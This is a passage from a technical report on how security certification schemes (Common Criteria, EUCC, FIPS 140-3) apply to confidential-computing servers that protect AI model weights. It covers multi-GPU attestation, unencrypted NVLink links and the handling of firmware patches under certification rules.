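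Makers and users did most of the repair work. Estonia suspended the affected certificates on its identity cards in November 2017 and let cardholders update to a different type of key. Intel and STMicroelectronics corrected their TPMs. Yubico had already replaced Infineon's library in new YubiKeys, but owners cannot update the firmware of old ones. Infineon had written a patch for its certified library by the time Roche published, but Roche knew of no Common Criteria evaluation that the patched version had passed.

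The certificates still accurately recorded what the laboratories had checked. The EUCC, the EU scheme that has applied since February 2025, gives everyone involved clearer duties. A certificate holder must analyse the impact of a newly reported vulnerability and inform the certification body, which can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

### Whether certified chips resist more

In *sec-certs: Examining the security certification practice for better vulnerability mitigation*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2024) used software to match Common Criteria certificates with entries in the US government's vulnerability database. They then compared the products' vulnerabilities with their assurance requirements. Some requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, which supports the idea that more thorough evaluation has some value.

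The evidence is only a correlation, and several other explanations are possible. Products at high assurance levels are mostly smart cards and similar chips, while those at low levels include operating systems and network equipment with far more code. Smart cards would therefore have fewer reported flaws even if evaluation had no effect. Their makers also publish little, and many outside researchers cannot get samples or documentation. The database also depends on what makers agree to call a vulnerability. Intel issued no CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, so a count based on CVEs would miss both.

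A fair test of certification would compare similar chips with and without certificates, with equally skilled people attacking each for the same amount of time. No such comparison appears to exist. Researchers tend to choose famous certified products, because breaking one gets more attention than breaking an obscure chip nobody expected to be secure. A list of notable failures therefore makes certified chips look worse than they are.

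The attacks give some support to the defence. Roche needed specialist knowledge, long preparation and expensive measuring equipment to copy a key from a YubiKey. Attackers used hobbyist equipment to extract attestation keys from the server processors, which their makers do not offer as physically resistant. Designing for AVA_VAN.5 very probably explains part of that difference, although a login device also has a much easier job than a server. ROCA fits the defence less well, because a certified chip produced keys that an attacker could break remotely.

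Certification seems to work best against known attacks that laboratories practise regularly, and worst against the kinds of mistakes that evaluators don't look for. An owner of weights would benefit from asking, before buying, how the maker would revoke and replace a compromised attestation key. If the key is fixed in the chip at the factory, as it is in the H100, the owner may have to stop trusting the chip.

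## Certifying a system assembled from several parts

A model with 500 gigabytes of weights does not fit into the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, so it might run on eight of them. The server also needs a processor, switches between the GPUs, drivers and a separate service that releases the decryption key. Each of these products could have its own certificate even if nobody has examined them together. According to Common Criteria, when one certified product provides something that another needs from its environment, this gives no formal assurance about how the two interact.

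Common Criteria has two methods for building on earlier evaluations, called composite and composed evaluation. Its 2022 edition, CC:2022, added multi-assurance evaluation, in which evaluators examine some functions of a product in more depth than others.

### How evidence passes from one developer to another

Composite evaluation is common for smart cards. A chip maker has its chip evaluated once, and several companies then write software for it. Each company has the chip and its software evaluated together, and the laboratory reuses the chip's results. Common Criteria calls the chip the base component and the software the dependent component. The composite result applies to the whole product and can reach any EAL, and it can include AVA_VAN.5, which requires resistance to attackers with High attack potential, provided the chip's own evaluation was at least as demanding.

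The evidence comes from several parties:

- The chip maker gives the software developer its security target and a manual of security requirements, such as a countermeasure that the software has to switch on.
- The chip's laboratory writes a shortened version of its confidential report for the second laboratory. It describes the attacks the evaluators tried, how they scored them, and which remaining weaknesses the software must compensate for.
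- The software developer shows that it met each requirement in the manual, or explains why the product is still secure without it.
- The integrator, which puts the parts together, proves that it combined the evaluated versions and supplies samples for testing.

The second laboratory then tests and attacks the combined product. It needs the shortened report for this, but the software developer does not have to see it. The chip maker still decides whether the first laboratory can release the report. If the chip maker refuses, or never asked for a shortened report, the composite evaluation cannot go ahead.

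The dependent component cannot rely on anything outside the base component's evaluated boundary, so a narrow boundary can leave out functions it needs. For example, if Intel had TDX evaluated without the enclave that signs attestation reports, a developer of software for confidential virtual machines could not rely on those reports in a composite evaluation.

Composed evaluation takes two products that laboratories have evaluated or are evaluating and focuses on how they work together. There are three composed assurance packages. CAP-A requires design information from the dependent product's developer but no help from the base product's developer. CAP-B requires more design detail and shows resistance to Basic attackers. CAP-C requires design detail down to individual modules and shows resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers, though evaluators still don't get all the evidence about the base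 product.

There is no stronger package, because evaluators would not have enough design information to search more thoroughly. Even if two products each passed AVA_VAN.5, their combination can therefore be certified only as resistant to Enhanced-Basic attackers. It would still pass if an 18-point attack, like the one on the X1's registers, could exploit the connection between the two products.

Composed evaluation has the advantage that it can work without a supplier's full cooperation. CAP-A is still possible if the base developer shares only what its own evaluation produced. A server maker whose suppliers have no certificates can also have the whole machine evaluated at EAL1 without their help. Neither evaluation would give an owner of model weights much assurance against a capable thief.

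Multi-assurance evaluation suits a product whose functions need different levels of scrutiny. The X1's key storage could be evaluated at AVA_VAN.5 and its driver at AVA_VAN.3, with a minimum level set for the whole product. If one module serves both functions, the laboratory applies both sets of requirements to it. This is better than two separate evaluations because evaluators examining the key storage must also consider the driver.

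This method has no procedure for passing evidence between companies. The developer must provide evidence for everything inside the boundary, so if a supplier refuses to share its evidence, the developer would probably move that supplier's part outside the boundary. Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2024) confirms that the method requires a PP-Configuration, a published combination of protection profiles and modules that assigns assurance requirements to each of its parts. None of the five profiles discussed earlier would give an accelerator maker a suitable PP-Configuration.

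The connection between a processor and a GPU causes a more basic difficulty. Both composite and composed evaluation are designed for layers, in which one component runs on top of another and the lower one does not depend on the upper. Software in a confidential virtual machine fits this description because it runs on the processor, but a GPU is a separate product that communicates with the processor over a channel. Common Criteria describes this arrangement but provides no evaluation method for it.

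It does list what can go wrong: the two products' security functions may not fit together, one product's assumptions about the other may be false, or a hidden channel may leak keys. A developer could have the processor and GPU evaluated together to check for these problems, but Intel and NVIDIA would then both have to give confidential evidence to the same laboratory.

### A confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs

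A rented server might have fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors, eight H100 GPUs and four NVSwitch chips, which carry data between the GPUs. The owner of the weights could run one confidential virtual machine that uses all eight GPUs. NVIDIA supports this combination with its data-centre driver version 570 or later and its firmware version 1.7.0 or later.

Software in the virtual machine decrypts the weights, and the driver encrypts them again for each GPU. The table lists the components that handle unencrypted weights or keys.

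| Component | Maker | What it handles unencrypted | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key service and key store | Model owner, cloud provider or specialist firm | Key to the weights | FIPS 140-3 validation for some key stores; the decision to release a key is outside that validation |
| Processor and TDX Module | Intel | Weights and all keys used in the virtual machine | Google's published review; no Common Criteria certificate found |
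| Guest operating system and its firmware | Operating system supplier, cloud provider | Weights, key to the weights, session keys | Measurements at startup; source code if it is open |
| Model-serving software and CUDA | Model owner and NVIDIA | Weights; key to the weights in the serving software | Owner's own review; parts of CUDA are closed-source |
| GPU driver | NVIDIA | Weights and session keys | NVIDIA's signed reference values; partly open source |
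| Eight H100s, including firmware and memory | NVIDIA | Weights, session keys, attestation keys | FIPS 140-3 Level 2 validation; signed reports; outside research |
| Four NVSwitches and the links to them | NVIDIA | Data that the GPUs exchange | Signed reports from the switches |

The table omits the hypervisor, the PCIe bus and the ordinary memory modules because they should carry only encrypted data, although the memory-bus attacks show that this encryption can fail. It also omits the server's management controller. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPUs block the controller's access to customers' data and leave it only basic information about the card's health. The attestation services of Intel and NVIDIA never receive the weights, but either could cause a theft by approving a machine it should have rejected.

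Apart from the key store, only the H100 has a certificate in the table, a FIPS validation whose boundary an owner would have to look up. A composite evaluation of the virtual machine's software could not begin without an evaluated version of TDX.

For now, owners can get a record of the configuration. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* divides a confidential server into layers and names who should supply the evidence for each. Its example is a Dell server with AMD processors and eight NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 GPUs. The server maker is responsible for the platform, the model provider shares responsibility for the guest software, and a separate authority controls the release of keys. The fingerprint of the guest software must be registered before the service releases real keys.

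This is a useful way to find out who is responsible for what, but it is not an evaluation. The tests in the example check that the virtual machine starts, attestation succeeds, the key service releases a test key and the model answers requests, but none of them tries to attack the system. The GPUs also run in single-GPU mode, so the example doesn't show how to protect data that moves between them.

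### Unencrypted links between GPUs

Protected PCIe is NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for the H100. As in single-GPU mode, the driver and the GPUs encrypt data on the bus to the processor. The GPUs send each other unencrypted data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them, because NVIDIA removed the encryption there to improve performance. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* restrict the mode to air-cooled servers in which one virtual machine gets all eight GPUs and all four switches.

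How much of the model crosses these links depends on the software. Often each GPU keeps its own share of the weights and sends the others only intermediate results. The weights would cross if the software loaded them onto one GPU and copied them to the rest, or during some kinds of training, when GPUs collect each other's shares. An owner can avoid that copying by sending each GPU its share directly over the encrypted bus. Intermediate results may still be worth stealing, because someone who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could in principle calculate its weights.

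In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a respondent confirms that a physical attacker could read data on NVLink but lists practical obstacles. Equipment that decodes NVLink may be hard to get because the technology is proprietary. The attacker would probably have to alter the circuit board, and the customer might notice slower or corrupted communication.

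A laboratory would count these obstacles in the attacker's score. Building bespoke equipment (7 points) over four months (13) with experts in several fields (8) comes to 28 points before adding anything for access, so an unencrypted link could pass AVA_VAN.5. But the result depends heavily on how scarce the equipment is. Companies that design or test NVLink products presumably have some. If a thief obtained it and needed only a month (4), the equipment might count as specialised (4), and the total would fall to 16, too low for AVA_VAN.4.

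A security target for this mode would need assumptions or checks in place of the encryption. The switches must be genuine and send data only to the right GPUs. NVIDIA has extended attestation to the switches, so the owner can check their identity and configuration. Giving all eight GPUs to one virtual machine also keeps other customers off the links. But attestation cannot detect a probe attached to the board, so the owner has to rely on the physical security of the operator's data centre.

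The forum reply calls the mode an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security". For a buyer who worries about physical access, that is a better description than the one in NVIDIA's post announcing the mode, which claims that the company's confidential computing makes such a trade-off unnecessary.

### Newer multi-GPU and rack-scale systems

In the Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's, NVIDIA also encrypts NVLink. NVIDIA says its HGX B200 and B300 systems support this for up to eight GPUs. According to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, dedicated circuits encrypt and decrypt at close to the link's full speed. As with Protected PCIe, an operator cannot divide the server between customers, because NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires all the GPUs on a host to go to one virtual machine.

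A security target for such a system would no longer have to assume that nobody taps the wires between GPUs. It should still state whether the switches decrypt the traffic, which Nertney and Mandakolathur leave open. Switches that combine results from several GPUs would need to read them, so a flaw in such a switch could expose the data even though the traffic on the wires is encrypted.

Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the approach to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the NVLink connections between them. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. The system has entered production. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

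NVIDIA makes the processors, GPUs and switches in this rack, which could make certification easier. The company would not need to persuade Intel or AMD to share a confidential report, and one laboratory could examine the links between the components. But the evaluation would be enormous, and owners would depend even more on a single company. These descriptions of the rack mention encryption and attestation but no Common Criteria certificate.

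A customer can verify cryptographically that encryption is on and which firmware is running. But the TDX Module could have passed this kind of check while it contained the five flaws that Google's team later found. VentureBeat is therefore only partly right to suggest that customers can now verify their protection cryptographically instead of trusting a cloud provider's contract.

### Combined attestation for a processor and its GPUs

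The owner of the eight-GPU server needs evidence about the processor, the virtual machine and every GPU, and evidence that they are all on the same computer. TEE.fail's attack on NVIDIA's attestation succeeded because a genuine GPU report could come from a different computer.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are working on a common format for this evidence. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) propose a single token for a TDX virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. The July 2026 draft is work in progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body.

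A verifier checks the evidence from each component and puts the results into the token, which has separate sections for TDX, the guest system and each GPU. The key service is expected to release a secret only if all the components are trustworthy and bound to one another. An optional field records whether the verifier has established that binding, but its value can be "unknown". An owner who wants protection against a substituted GPU should therefore require the value "true".

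The TDX section includes a fingerprint of the TDX Module, the module's security version number, the verifier's judgement of whether the platform is up to date, and the numbers of any relevant Intel security advisories. For the GPU, the verifier compares the measurements with NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values, including those for the driver and firmware. It records which measurements matched, which differed and which had no reference value.

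Kostal and colleagues assume that the GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. This assumption excludes the eight-GPU example, in which the GPUs have to exchange data to run the model. An owner could still use the format to check each component, but only outside its stated trust model. The format covers only TDX, so it would not apply to the Vera processors in NVIDIA's new rack.

The sample token shows why an owner should read more than the overall result. That result is "affirming", the verdict for a trustworthy system, yet the TDX platform is "OutOfDate" and has two open advisories, and two of the GPU's four groups of measurements had no reference values to match. A key service that checked only the overall result would accept the token. The sample appears to combine unrelated data, since its measurements name a Blackwell chip and its model field decodes to a Hopper one, so it is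 not evidence of how a real service would decide.

The token has no field for Common Criteria or FIPS status. Its many "cert" fields refer to the digital certificates that authenticate signing keys. In the closest field, Microsoft records its own judgement that the customer's guest system is configured to meet Azure's compliance baseline.

AMD's version fields don't carry certification status either. According to the IETF, an attestation report from an SEV-SNP processor lists a security patch level for each firmware component. AMD issues a digital certificate for each chip's key at particular patch levels, and the verifier compares those levels with the ones in the report. The digital certificate also names the chip's product and revision, such as "Milan-B0". An owner can learn from this that the report comes from a particular AMD chip with particular firmware, but not whether any laboratory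 has examined that firmware.

### Linking an attestation to a certificate

Attestation identifies the firmware version that is running, while a security certificate records how a laboratory examined a particular version. An owner needs both because a server can attest correctly to firmware that no laboratory has examined, even if the maker holds a certificate for a different version.

The owner could connect them through the policy of the key service:

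1. The owner takes the exact versions and required settings from the security target and the certification report.
2. The owner finds the fingerprint of each version. T-Head's certificate for its TH1520 chip prints them, but with most products the owner would have to trust the maker's list of reference values.
3. The owner enters the fingerprints and settings in the policy, together with the certificate's number and expiry date.
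4. When a virtual machine requests the key, the verifier checks the evidence, and the key service compares the measurements with the policy.
5. The key service confirms that the certification body has not withdrawn the certificate, then releases the key.

Attestation would also help with a weakness of composite evaluation on rented servers. According to atsec, ALC_COMP, one of the five requirement families for such evaluations, ensures that the evaluated version of the dependent component is installed in the evaluated version of the base component. The integrator supplies the proof, and on a rented server the integrator may be the cloud operator. Attestation lets the owner of the weights check the versions without relying on the operator's paperwork.

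The comparison should use fingerprints wherever possible. Makers raise a security version number when they fix a vulnerability, so two different builds can have the same number, and verifiers normally accept any number above a minimum. The TDX Module's fingerprint can identify the exact build that a certificate covers, but AMD's patch levels alone may not. The drawback of requiring an exact match is that the key service would reject a newly patched version until the certificate covered it.

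Attestation also cannot confirm a certificate's conditions about the surroundings, such as trustworthy guards. The owner would have to check those by other means.

The draft could include a certification field in each section of the token. A simple "yes" would be misleading, since Huawei's kernel and NVIDIA's vehicle hypervisor both have certificates that cover very little of what an owner of weights needs. The field would have to identify the certificate and the security target, and preferably give the AVA_VAN level. The certification body would be the best signer for the field, because it can withdraw the certificate.

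Even then, the token's all-or-nothing rule would not work for certification. If the TDX Module, the guest system and all eight GPUs each had a valid certificate, a key service might treat the whole system as certified, although no laboratory would have tested how the driver handles keys between the processor and the GPUs, or what the GPUs send one another over NVLink.

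## Keeping a certificate through firmware and driver updates

A certificate covers one exact version of a product, so every repair creates a version that no laboratory has examined. The owner of the weights must then either keep using the certified version despite its known flaw or install the repaired one, which has no certificate.

ISO/IEC's *1st DTS 9569 Patch Management* (2022), a draft extension to Common Criteria, describes the risks of patching a certified product and of leaving it unpatched. An owner who keeps the certified version accepts a known flaw and should add other protections against it. Installing the patch may bring in a new flaw that the developer introduced while fixing the old one.

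Common Criteria itself has no dedicated method for evaluating only what has changed in a product, so certification bodies have written their own procedures, known as assurance continuity. Developers often avoid them because of the cost and delay. Fritsch and Tallón report in *Towards Creating an Extension for Patch Management*, an early version of the ISO/IEC proposal, that makers re-certify patched products only when regulation requires it. Users in those settings may not be allowed to install the patch until re-certification is finished, so the certification requirement leaves the flaw unpatched until then.

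### Impact analysis, maintenance and re-evaluation

Suppose the maker of the X1, the fictional accelerator, has a certificate for firmware 1.0 and releases firmware 1.1. ANSSI's *Assurance continuity* (2025), the procedure of the French cybersecurity agency, shows what happens next:

1. The developer writes an impact analysis report. It lists each change since version 1.0, the evaluation evidence that the change affects, and the likely effect on assurance.
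2. The developer sends the report and the new version to the certification body. The laboratory can give a preliminary opinion, but only from reading the report.
3. The certification body decides whether the changes are minor or major.
4. If they are minor, it issues a maintenance report for version 1.1. If they are major, it sends a refusal, and the developer can apply for a re-evaluation. The laboratory then reuses whatever earlier results still apply, and a successful re-evaluation leads to a new certificate.

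The comparison always starts from the certified version. If the developer skips this procedure for versions 1.1 and 1.2, the report for 1.3 has to cover every change since 1.0. Small changes may therefore add up to one too large for maintenance if the developer waits.

Nobody retests the product after a minor change, so a maintenance report depends on the developer's account of its changes. ANSSI does not allow the analysis to reopen any evaluation task unless the developer has changed its working environment, for example by adding a factory.

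The maintenance report confirms only that version 1.1 would have been as resistant as version 1.0 on the day of the original certificate. ANSSI notes that the report does not consider attacks that have appeared since, so one issued in 2026 could extend a 2024 certificate for a server processor without anyone having considered the TEE.fail attack. A certificate holder who wants the product tested against newer attacks can request a re-assessment, in which the same laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product.

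Security fixes fit this procedure badly. Fritsch and Tallón point out that a typical fix matches none of the examples of major changes in the international guidance. It doesn't alter the functional or assurance requirements, and it isn't necessarily a collection of small changes with a large combined effect. The only remaining clue is whether the fix affects the evidence that the evaluators used. Evaluators don't see the source code at EAL1, so changing the code leaves the evidence intact. They do see it at EAL4 and above, so a fix always changes the evidence, which makes the certificate harder to keep after a more thorough evaluation.

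### The EU's definitions of minor and major changes

A maker with an EUCC certificate promises that every product it sells under the certificate is strictly identical to the one the laboratory evaluated, so the rules on changes are important for any product that receives regular updates. The scheme referred to "minor" and "major" changes without defining them until the end of 2025, when the European Commission added definitions in Regulation 2025/2462. A change is major if it may adversely affect the assurance that the certificate expresses, and minor if it does not.

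The Commission's examples are in the regulation's introductory recitals:

| Minor | Major |
|---|---|
| Editorial changes | Changes to the claimed assurance requirements, except those for handling flaws |
| Changes to the surroundings that leave the target of evaluation as it was | Weaker or different controls on the development site that could affect secure production |
| Changes to the target that do not affect the assurance evidence | Changes to the target that fix an exploitable vulnerability |
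| Changes to the development site with no effect on existing safeguards | Several minor changes that together have a significant effect on security |

The third example of a major change covers security patches, which Fritsch and Tallón had proposed to count as minor updates. The Commission reasons that even a bug fix with a narrow purpose can have unpredictable effects. That is a fair concern about firmware that controls access to memory, but classifying patches as major changes puts the most urgent repairs through the slowest process.

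Whether a repair is major or minor can depend on whether the flaw is "exploitable", meaning that an attacker of the certified strength could use it. The register attack on the X1 scored 18 points, so on an X1 certified at AVA_VAN.3 it would be a residual vulnerability. The Commission's example would not apply, and the maker could at least argue that the repair was minor. If someone then published the attack, its score would fall to 4, the flaw would become exploitable, and customers would need the repair most. The same repair would now be a major change.

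Under these definitions, a maker who wants to keep a certificate for years has another reason to draw a narrow boundary and leave out the software that handles the owner's session keys. If the X1's driver is outside the target of evaluation, a new driver changes only the surroundings and normally counts as a minor change, whereas the same update may require a re-evaluation if the driver is inside.

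### Patch procedures that the laboratory assesses in advance

Makers can avoid some of this delay by having their patch procedure assessed during the original certification. The European Commission requires the procedure to cover how the maker develops and releases patches, how the product installs them, and how evaluators check that the installation mechanism works. The laboratory confirms that the maker has built the mechanism as described and that the target of evaluation is separate enough from the rest of the product that patches elsewhere cannot weaken it. The public certification report must include the outcome, so buyers can check whether a product has such a procedure.

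Once the product is on the market, the procedure covers three kinds of patch. The maker has five working days to take the step in the second column.

| What the patch changes | What the maker does | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Functions outside the target of evaluation | Reports the patch to the certification body | None |
| The target, through a kind of minor change agreed in advance | Sends the patch to the laboratory for review | The certification body updates the certificate if appropriate |
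| The target, to repair a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects on security | Sends the patch to the laboratory for re-evaluation, and may release it meanwhile | The certification body starts its work after hearing from the laboratory |

The procedure in the last row fixes the worst feature of the older one by letting customers repair a critical flaw without waiting for the laboratory. But the Commission sets no deadline for the re-evaluation and doesn't declare the patched version certified in the meantime. An owner whose contract or internal policy requires certified firmware would still have to decide what to do during those months.

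If a patch makes a major change to repair a vulnerability without critical effects, the maker has to go through the ordinary review. The regulation's definitions do not include "critical", so certification bodies will have to decide which effects count as critical, and they may reach different answers.

The 2022 ISO/IEC draft let each certification scheme define its own categories of update, but suggested criteria such as how much source code has changed, whether the design has changed, and whether the update only corrects flaws or also adds functions. A scheme could have used these criteria to create a fast route for any small patch that only repairs security flaws. The Commission's fast route instead depends on how serious the flaw is, so a ten-line repair of a moderately serious flaw could wait longer than a large rewrite that fixes a critical one.

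Certificate holders must also analyze reported vulnerabilities when no patch exists yet, and where applicable the analysis must score the attack against the certificate's AVA_VAN level. If the flaw is exploitable but fixable, the holder proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate. If it is exploitable and can't be fixed, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. A chip with an unfixable flaw of the kind TEE.fail exploits would lose its certificate under this rule, provided its security target had included physical attackers.

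The certification body can also suspend a certificate, normally for up to 42 days and never for more than a year in total. The holder must tell its customers and stop advertising the product as certified. The certificate formally remains valid during a suspension, so a key service that checks only for expiry or withdrawal would not detect the suspension.

### Flaw remediation and patch management as assurance requirements

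Common Criteria has long had a family of requirements, ALC_FLR, for how developers handle flaws after a product is released. It often accounts for the plus sign in "EAL4+", and it has three levels:

- **ALC_FLR.1:** the developer tracks reported flaws and gives users information, corrections and guidance.
- **ALC_FLR.2:** users also get a way to report flaws. The developer must have procedures to correct the reported flaws and safeguards against introducing new ones.
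- **ALC_FLR.3:** the developer must also respond promptly and send reports and corrections automatically to registered users who may be affected.

An owner of weights would benefit most from ALC_FLR.3, since a flaw in an enclave can expose a model before the owner hears of the flaw. NVIDIA's hypervisor for vehicles and Huawei's HongMeng kernel both have only ALC_FLR.1. At every ALC_FLR level, the laboratory examines the developer's procedures, but nobody has to test a correction that the developer releases after certification.

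ISO/IEC (2023) added a further requirement, ALC_PAM, in the technical specification TS 9569. ALC_FLR covers how a developer handles flaws, while ALC_PAM covers how it develops, tests and releases patches of any kind. A developer who claims ALC_PAM must also meet ALC_FLR.2, so NVIDIA and Huawei would both first need a higher ALC_FLR level than they have now.

The 2022 draft details the requirement, though the published wording may differ. The developer must document when it releases patches, who tests them and how users learn about them. For each patch, it must write a report that lists the flaws, the changes and their effect on security. It must also update the evaluation evidence so that a laboratory could start a re-evaluation without waiting for new documents. The developer must tell users when support will end and keep releasing patches until then.

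Evaluators check whether the developer follows these rules in practice. They look at records of past decisions, who approves updates, and who can use the signing keys. They also install at least one example patch and analyse whether an attacker could bypass the check on a patch's authenticity. If the product is new and has no patch history, they can accept records from similar products or a rehearsal.

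All of this happens before the first real patch exists. ISO/IEC states that the requirements in TS 9569 do not include evaluating or testing the final, patched product. They give the owner reason to think the next patch will come from a careful developer and install safely, but the patch itself may go unexamined.

The draft suggests several ways certification bodies could use this extra evidence. They could give security patches priority, or let the laboratory begin without prior approval. Giving priority works only if a patch contains nothing except security fixes, and most makers combine fixes with other changes. Users could also rely on the laboratory's report on a patch without waiting for the certification body to review it. The report would come sooner, but nobody would have checked the laboratory's work.

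### Changed versions under NIAP and FIPS 140-3

In the United States, NIAP also distinguishes maintenance from re-evaluation and asks developers for an impact analysis. A product normally stays on its list for two years unless the developer extends the period. Most of NIAP's profiles require only AVA_VAN.1 and no examination of source code, so by Fritsch and Tallón's reasoning, a bug fix should rarely affect the evidence, and maintenance should be easier to obtain than after an EAL4 evaluation. A server certified under NIAP's profile could keep its certificate current through firmware updates more easily than the X1 could, largely because the laboratory examined less of the firmware.

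Under FIPS 140-3, the process for keeping a certificate after an update depends on how much the update affects security. If it affects nothing relevant to security, the laboratory confirms this and NIST adds the new version to the existing certificate. If it affects less than about 30% of the security-relevant features, the laboratory retests those features. Larger changes need a full validation. NIST also has a quicker process for updates that fix a flaw listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the laboratory then concentrates on the fix.

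NVIDIA's validation for the H100 must go through one of these routes whenever an update changes something inside the module's boundary. A correction to the firewall around the GPU's memory might count as irrelevant to security under FIPS, because the standard protects keys and not weights. NIST could then add the new version quickly, but no one would have tested the corrected firewall, which matters most to the owner of the weights.

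### How often NVIDIA and AMD release new versions

NVIDIA's release notes show how soon a certified accelerator's firmware and driver would become outdated. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) published a confidential-computing release with driver 580.65.06. It required firmware 1.8.0 or later on most Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, and firmware 1.2.0 on Blackwell systems. NVIDIA revised the notes that month to change a required firmware version for Blackwell.

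New drivers then came quickly in early 2026. NVIDIA released *Version 580.126.16(Linux)* (2026) on 9 February, *Version 595.58.03(Linux)/595.97(Windows)* (2026) on 24 March, and *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026) on 28 April. In April it also updated the older 580 series to version 580.159.03 (NVIDIA, 2026).

That makes at least five Linux drivers from August 2025 to April 2026, four of them in the last three months. The true number is probably higher, because NVIDIA's notes for the 580 series went from the second edition in August 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) to the eighth by April, although some editions, such as January's (NVIDIA, 2026), are for Windows drivers. These are general data-centre drivers, and NVIDIA may not support confidential mode on all of them. The count also leaves out changes to the model's weights.

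Some updates have nothing to do with security. Hopper firmware 1.6.0 made a GPU more likely to disappear from the server's internal bus during a power cycle, and version 1.7.0 fixed this. A data centre would want the fix, which creates a new version just as a security patch does.

Confidential mode also makes it harder to stay on an old driver. NVIDIA's customers can often run newer CUDA software on an older driver, but the August 2025 release does not support this in confidential mode. An owner who keeps a certified driver may therefore have to keep the matching CUDA version too, and may become unable to run new model-serving software long before the certificate expires.

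AMD's firmware changes at a similar pace. On 10 February 2026, AMD (2026) published a bulletin listing 20 vulnerabilities in its EPYC server processors. Eleven of them affect SEV-SNP, and AMD found all eleven itself. Several could have let a malicious hypervisor alter a virtual machine's memory, and a few might have let it read some of that memory.

AMD fixed six of the eleven flaws on its Genoa processors through three SEV firmware versions, released on 28 March, 8 May and 27 June 2025. A certificate for the first version would have been two releases behind after 13 weeks.

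One of the repairs disables SEV-ES, an older form of protected virtual machine, whenever SEV-SNP is on. A security target that specified both at once would no longer be accurate, so a certification body could hardly treat this repair as minor. Another flaw also needs an update to the operating system, which would probably be outside the target of evaluation. In April 2026, AMD revised the bulletin to change the repaired firmware version listed for some Genoa flaws. Owners who had copied the February list into a key service's policy would have had to correct the policy.

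### A dated example from AMD's bulletin

One of these flaws, CVE-2025-29939, is a good test of the different routes because it concerns confidentiality. SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory. An attacker who controlled the host could write to this table while SEV-SNP was starting, and might then be able to read or alter a customer's memory, including any weights in it.

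AMD released the repaired Genoa firmware, version 1.37.31, to server makers on 27 June 2025 and disclosed the flaw on 10 February 2026. The rest of this example is hypothetical, since no Common Criteria certificate for SEV-SNP is known. In the example, AMD held an EAL4 certificate for the previous version, and today's EU rules already applied.

The assumed durations are:

- six weeks for server makers and the cloud operator to install the patch, which they finish on 8 August 2025
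- two weeks for AMD to write its impact analysis, and six more for the certification body to decide whether the change is minor
- four months for a re-evaluation, or two if AMD has kept its evidence up to date under ALC_PAM
- one month for the certification body to issue a new certificate

In the example for FIPS 140-3, the firmware is assumed to belong to a validated module. The laboratory takes two months, and the module then spends 377 days in NIST's queue, as one from Amazon Web Services did.

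| Route | When the certificate covers the patch (assumed) | Time the patch runs without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance as a minor change, including under NIAP | 22 August 2025 | 2 weeks |
| ALC_PAM with a fast-track re-evaluation | 4 October 2025 | 8 weeks |
| EUCC patch procedure for a critical flaw | 4 December 2025 | 17 weeks |
| Ordinary re-evaluation as a major change | 22 January 2026 | 24 weeks |
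| FIPS 140-3 in the ordinary queue | 8 September 2026 | 57 weeks |
| ALC_PAM without a re-evaluation | Never | Indefinitely |

The first row is unlikely to apply to this flaw under the EUCC, because the patch fixes a vulnerability that a malicious host could probably exploit. The third row applies only if the flaw counts as critical. AMD rates it 6.9 on CVSS, a public 10-point scale on which "critical" starts at 9.0, and the most serious flaw in the bulletin scores 8.7. If certification bodies used that scale, none of the 20 flaws would qualify for the fast route, even though this one could expose an entire model. A certification body would do better to judge the flaw by its effect on the assets in the security target.

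The time in the FIPS row is a pessimistic estimate. The quicker route for published vulnerabilities might have shortened it, but AMD did not publish this flaw until February 2026, so that route may not have been open in the summer of 2025.

An owner who insisted on certified firmware would have waited until January 2026 under the ordinary procedure, almost seven months after AMD released the patch. Waiting was risky even while the flaw was secret, because the attacker in this case is whoever controls the host, and cloud operators receive new firmware long before the public bulletin. An operator could compare the old and new versions, work out what AMD had repaired, and use the flaw against customers who still demanded the old version.

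The new certificate would also have been out of date when it arrived, because AMD had released another firmware package for Genoa more than five weeks earlier, on 15 December 2025. The owner would have faced the same choice again.

### Certifying the process instead of each patch

The example is a strong reason to certify the way a maker produces patches. A laboratory that needs several months to evaluate each version can't keep up with a maker that releases one every few weeks. The signing keys, test rules and installation mechanism change much less often than the firmware, so an evaluation of them stays useful for longer. Owners could then install security patches immediately, with some independent evidence that the maker works carefully and that nobody can forge its patches.

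The objection to evaluating only the update process is that nobody independent has tested the firmware that protects the weights. A careful process reduces mistakes but does not rule them out, and the people who judge a patch's effect on security work for the company that wants to release it. Skipping re-evaluation also loses work that goes beyond checking the repair. According to the ISO/IEC draft, the laboratory may look for similar errors elsewhere in the product and work out why it missed the flaw the first time.

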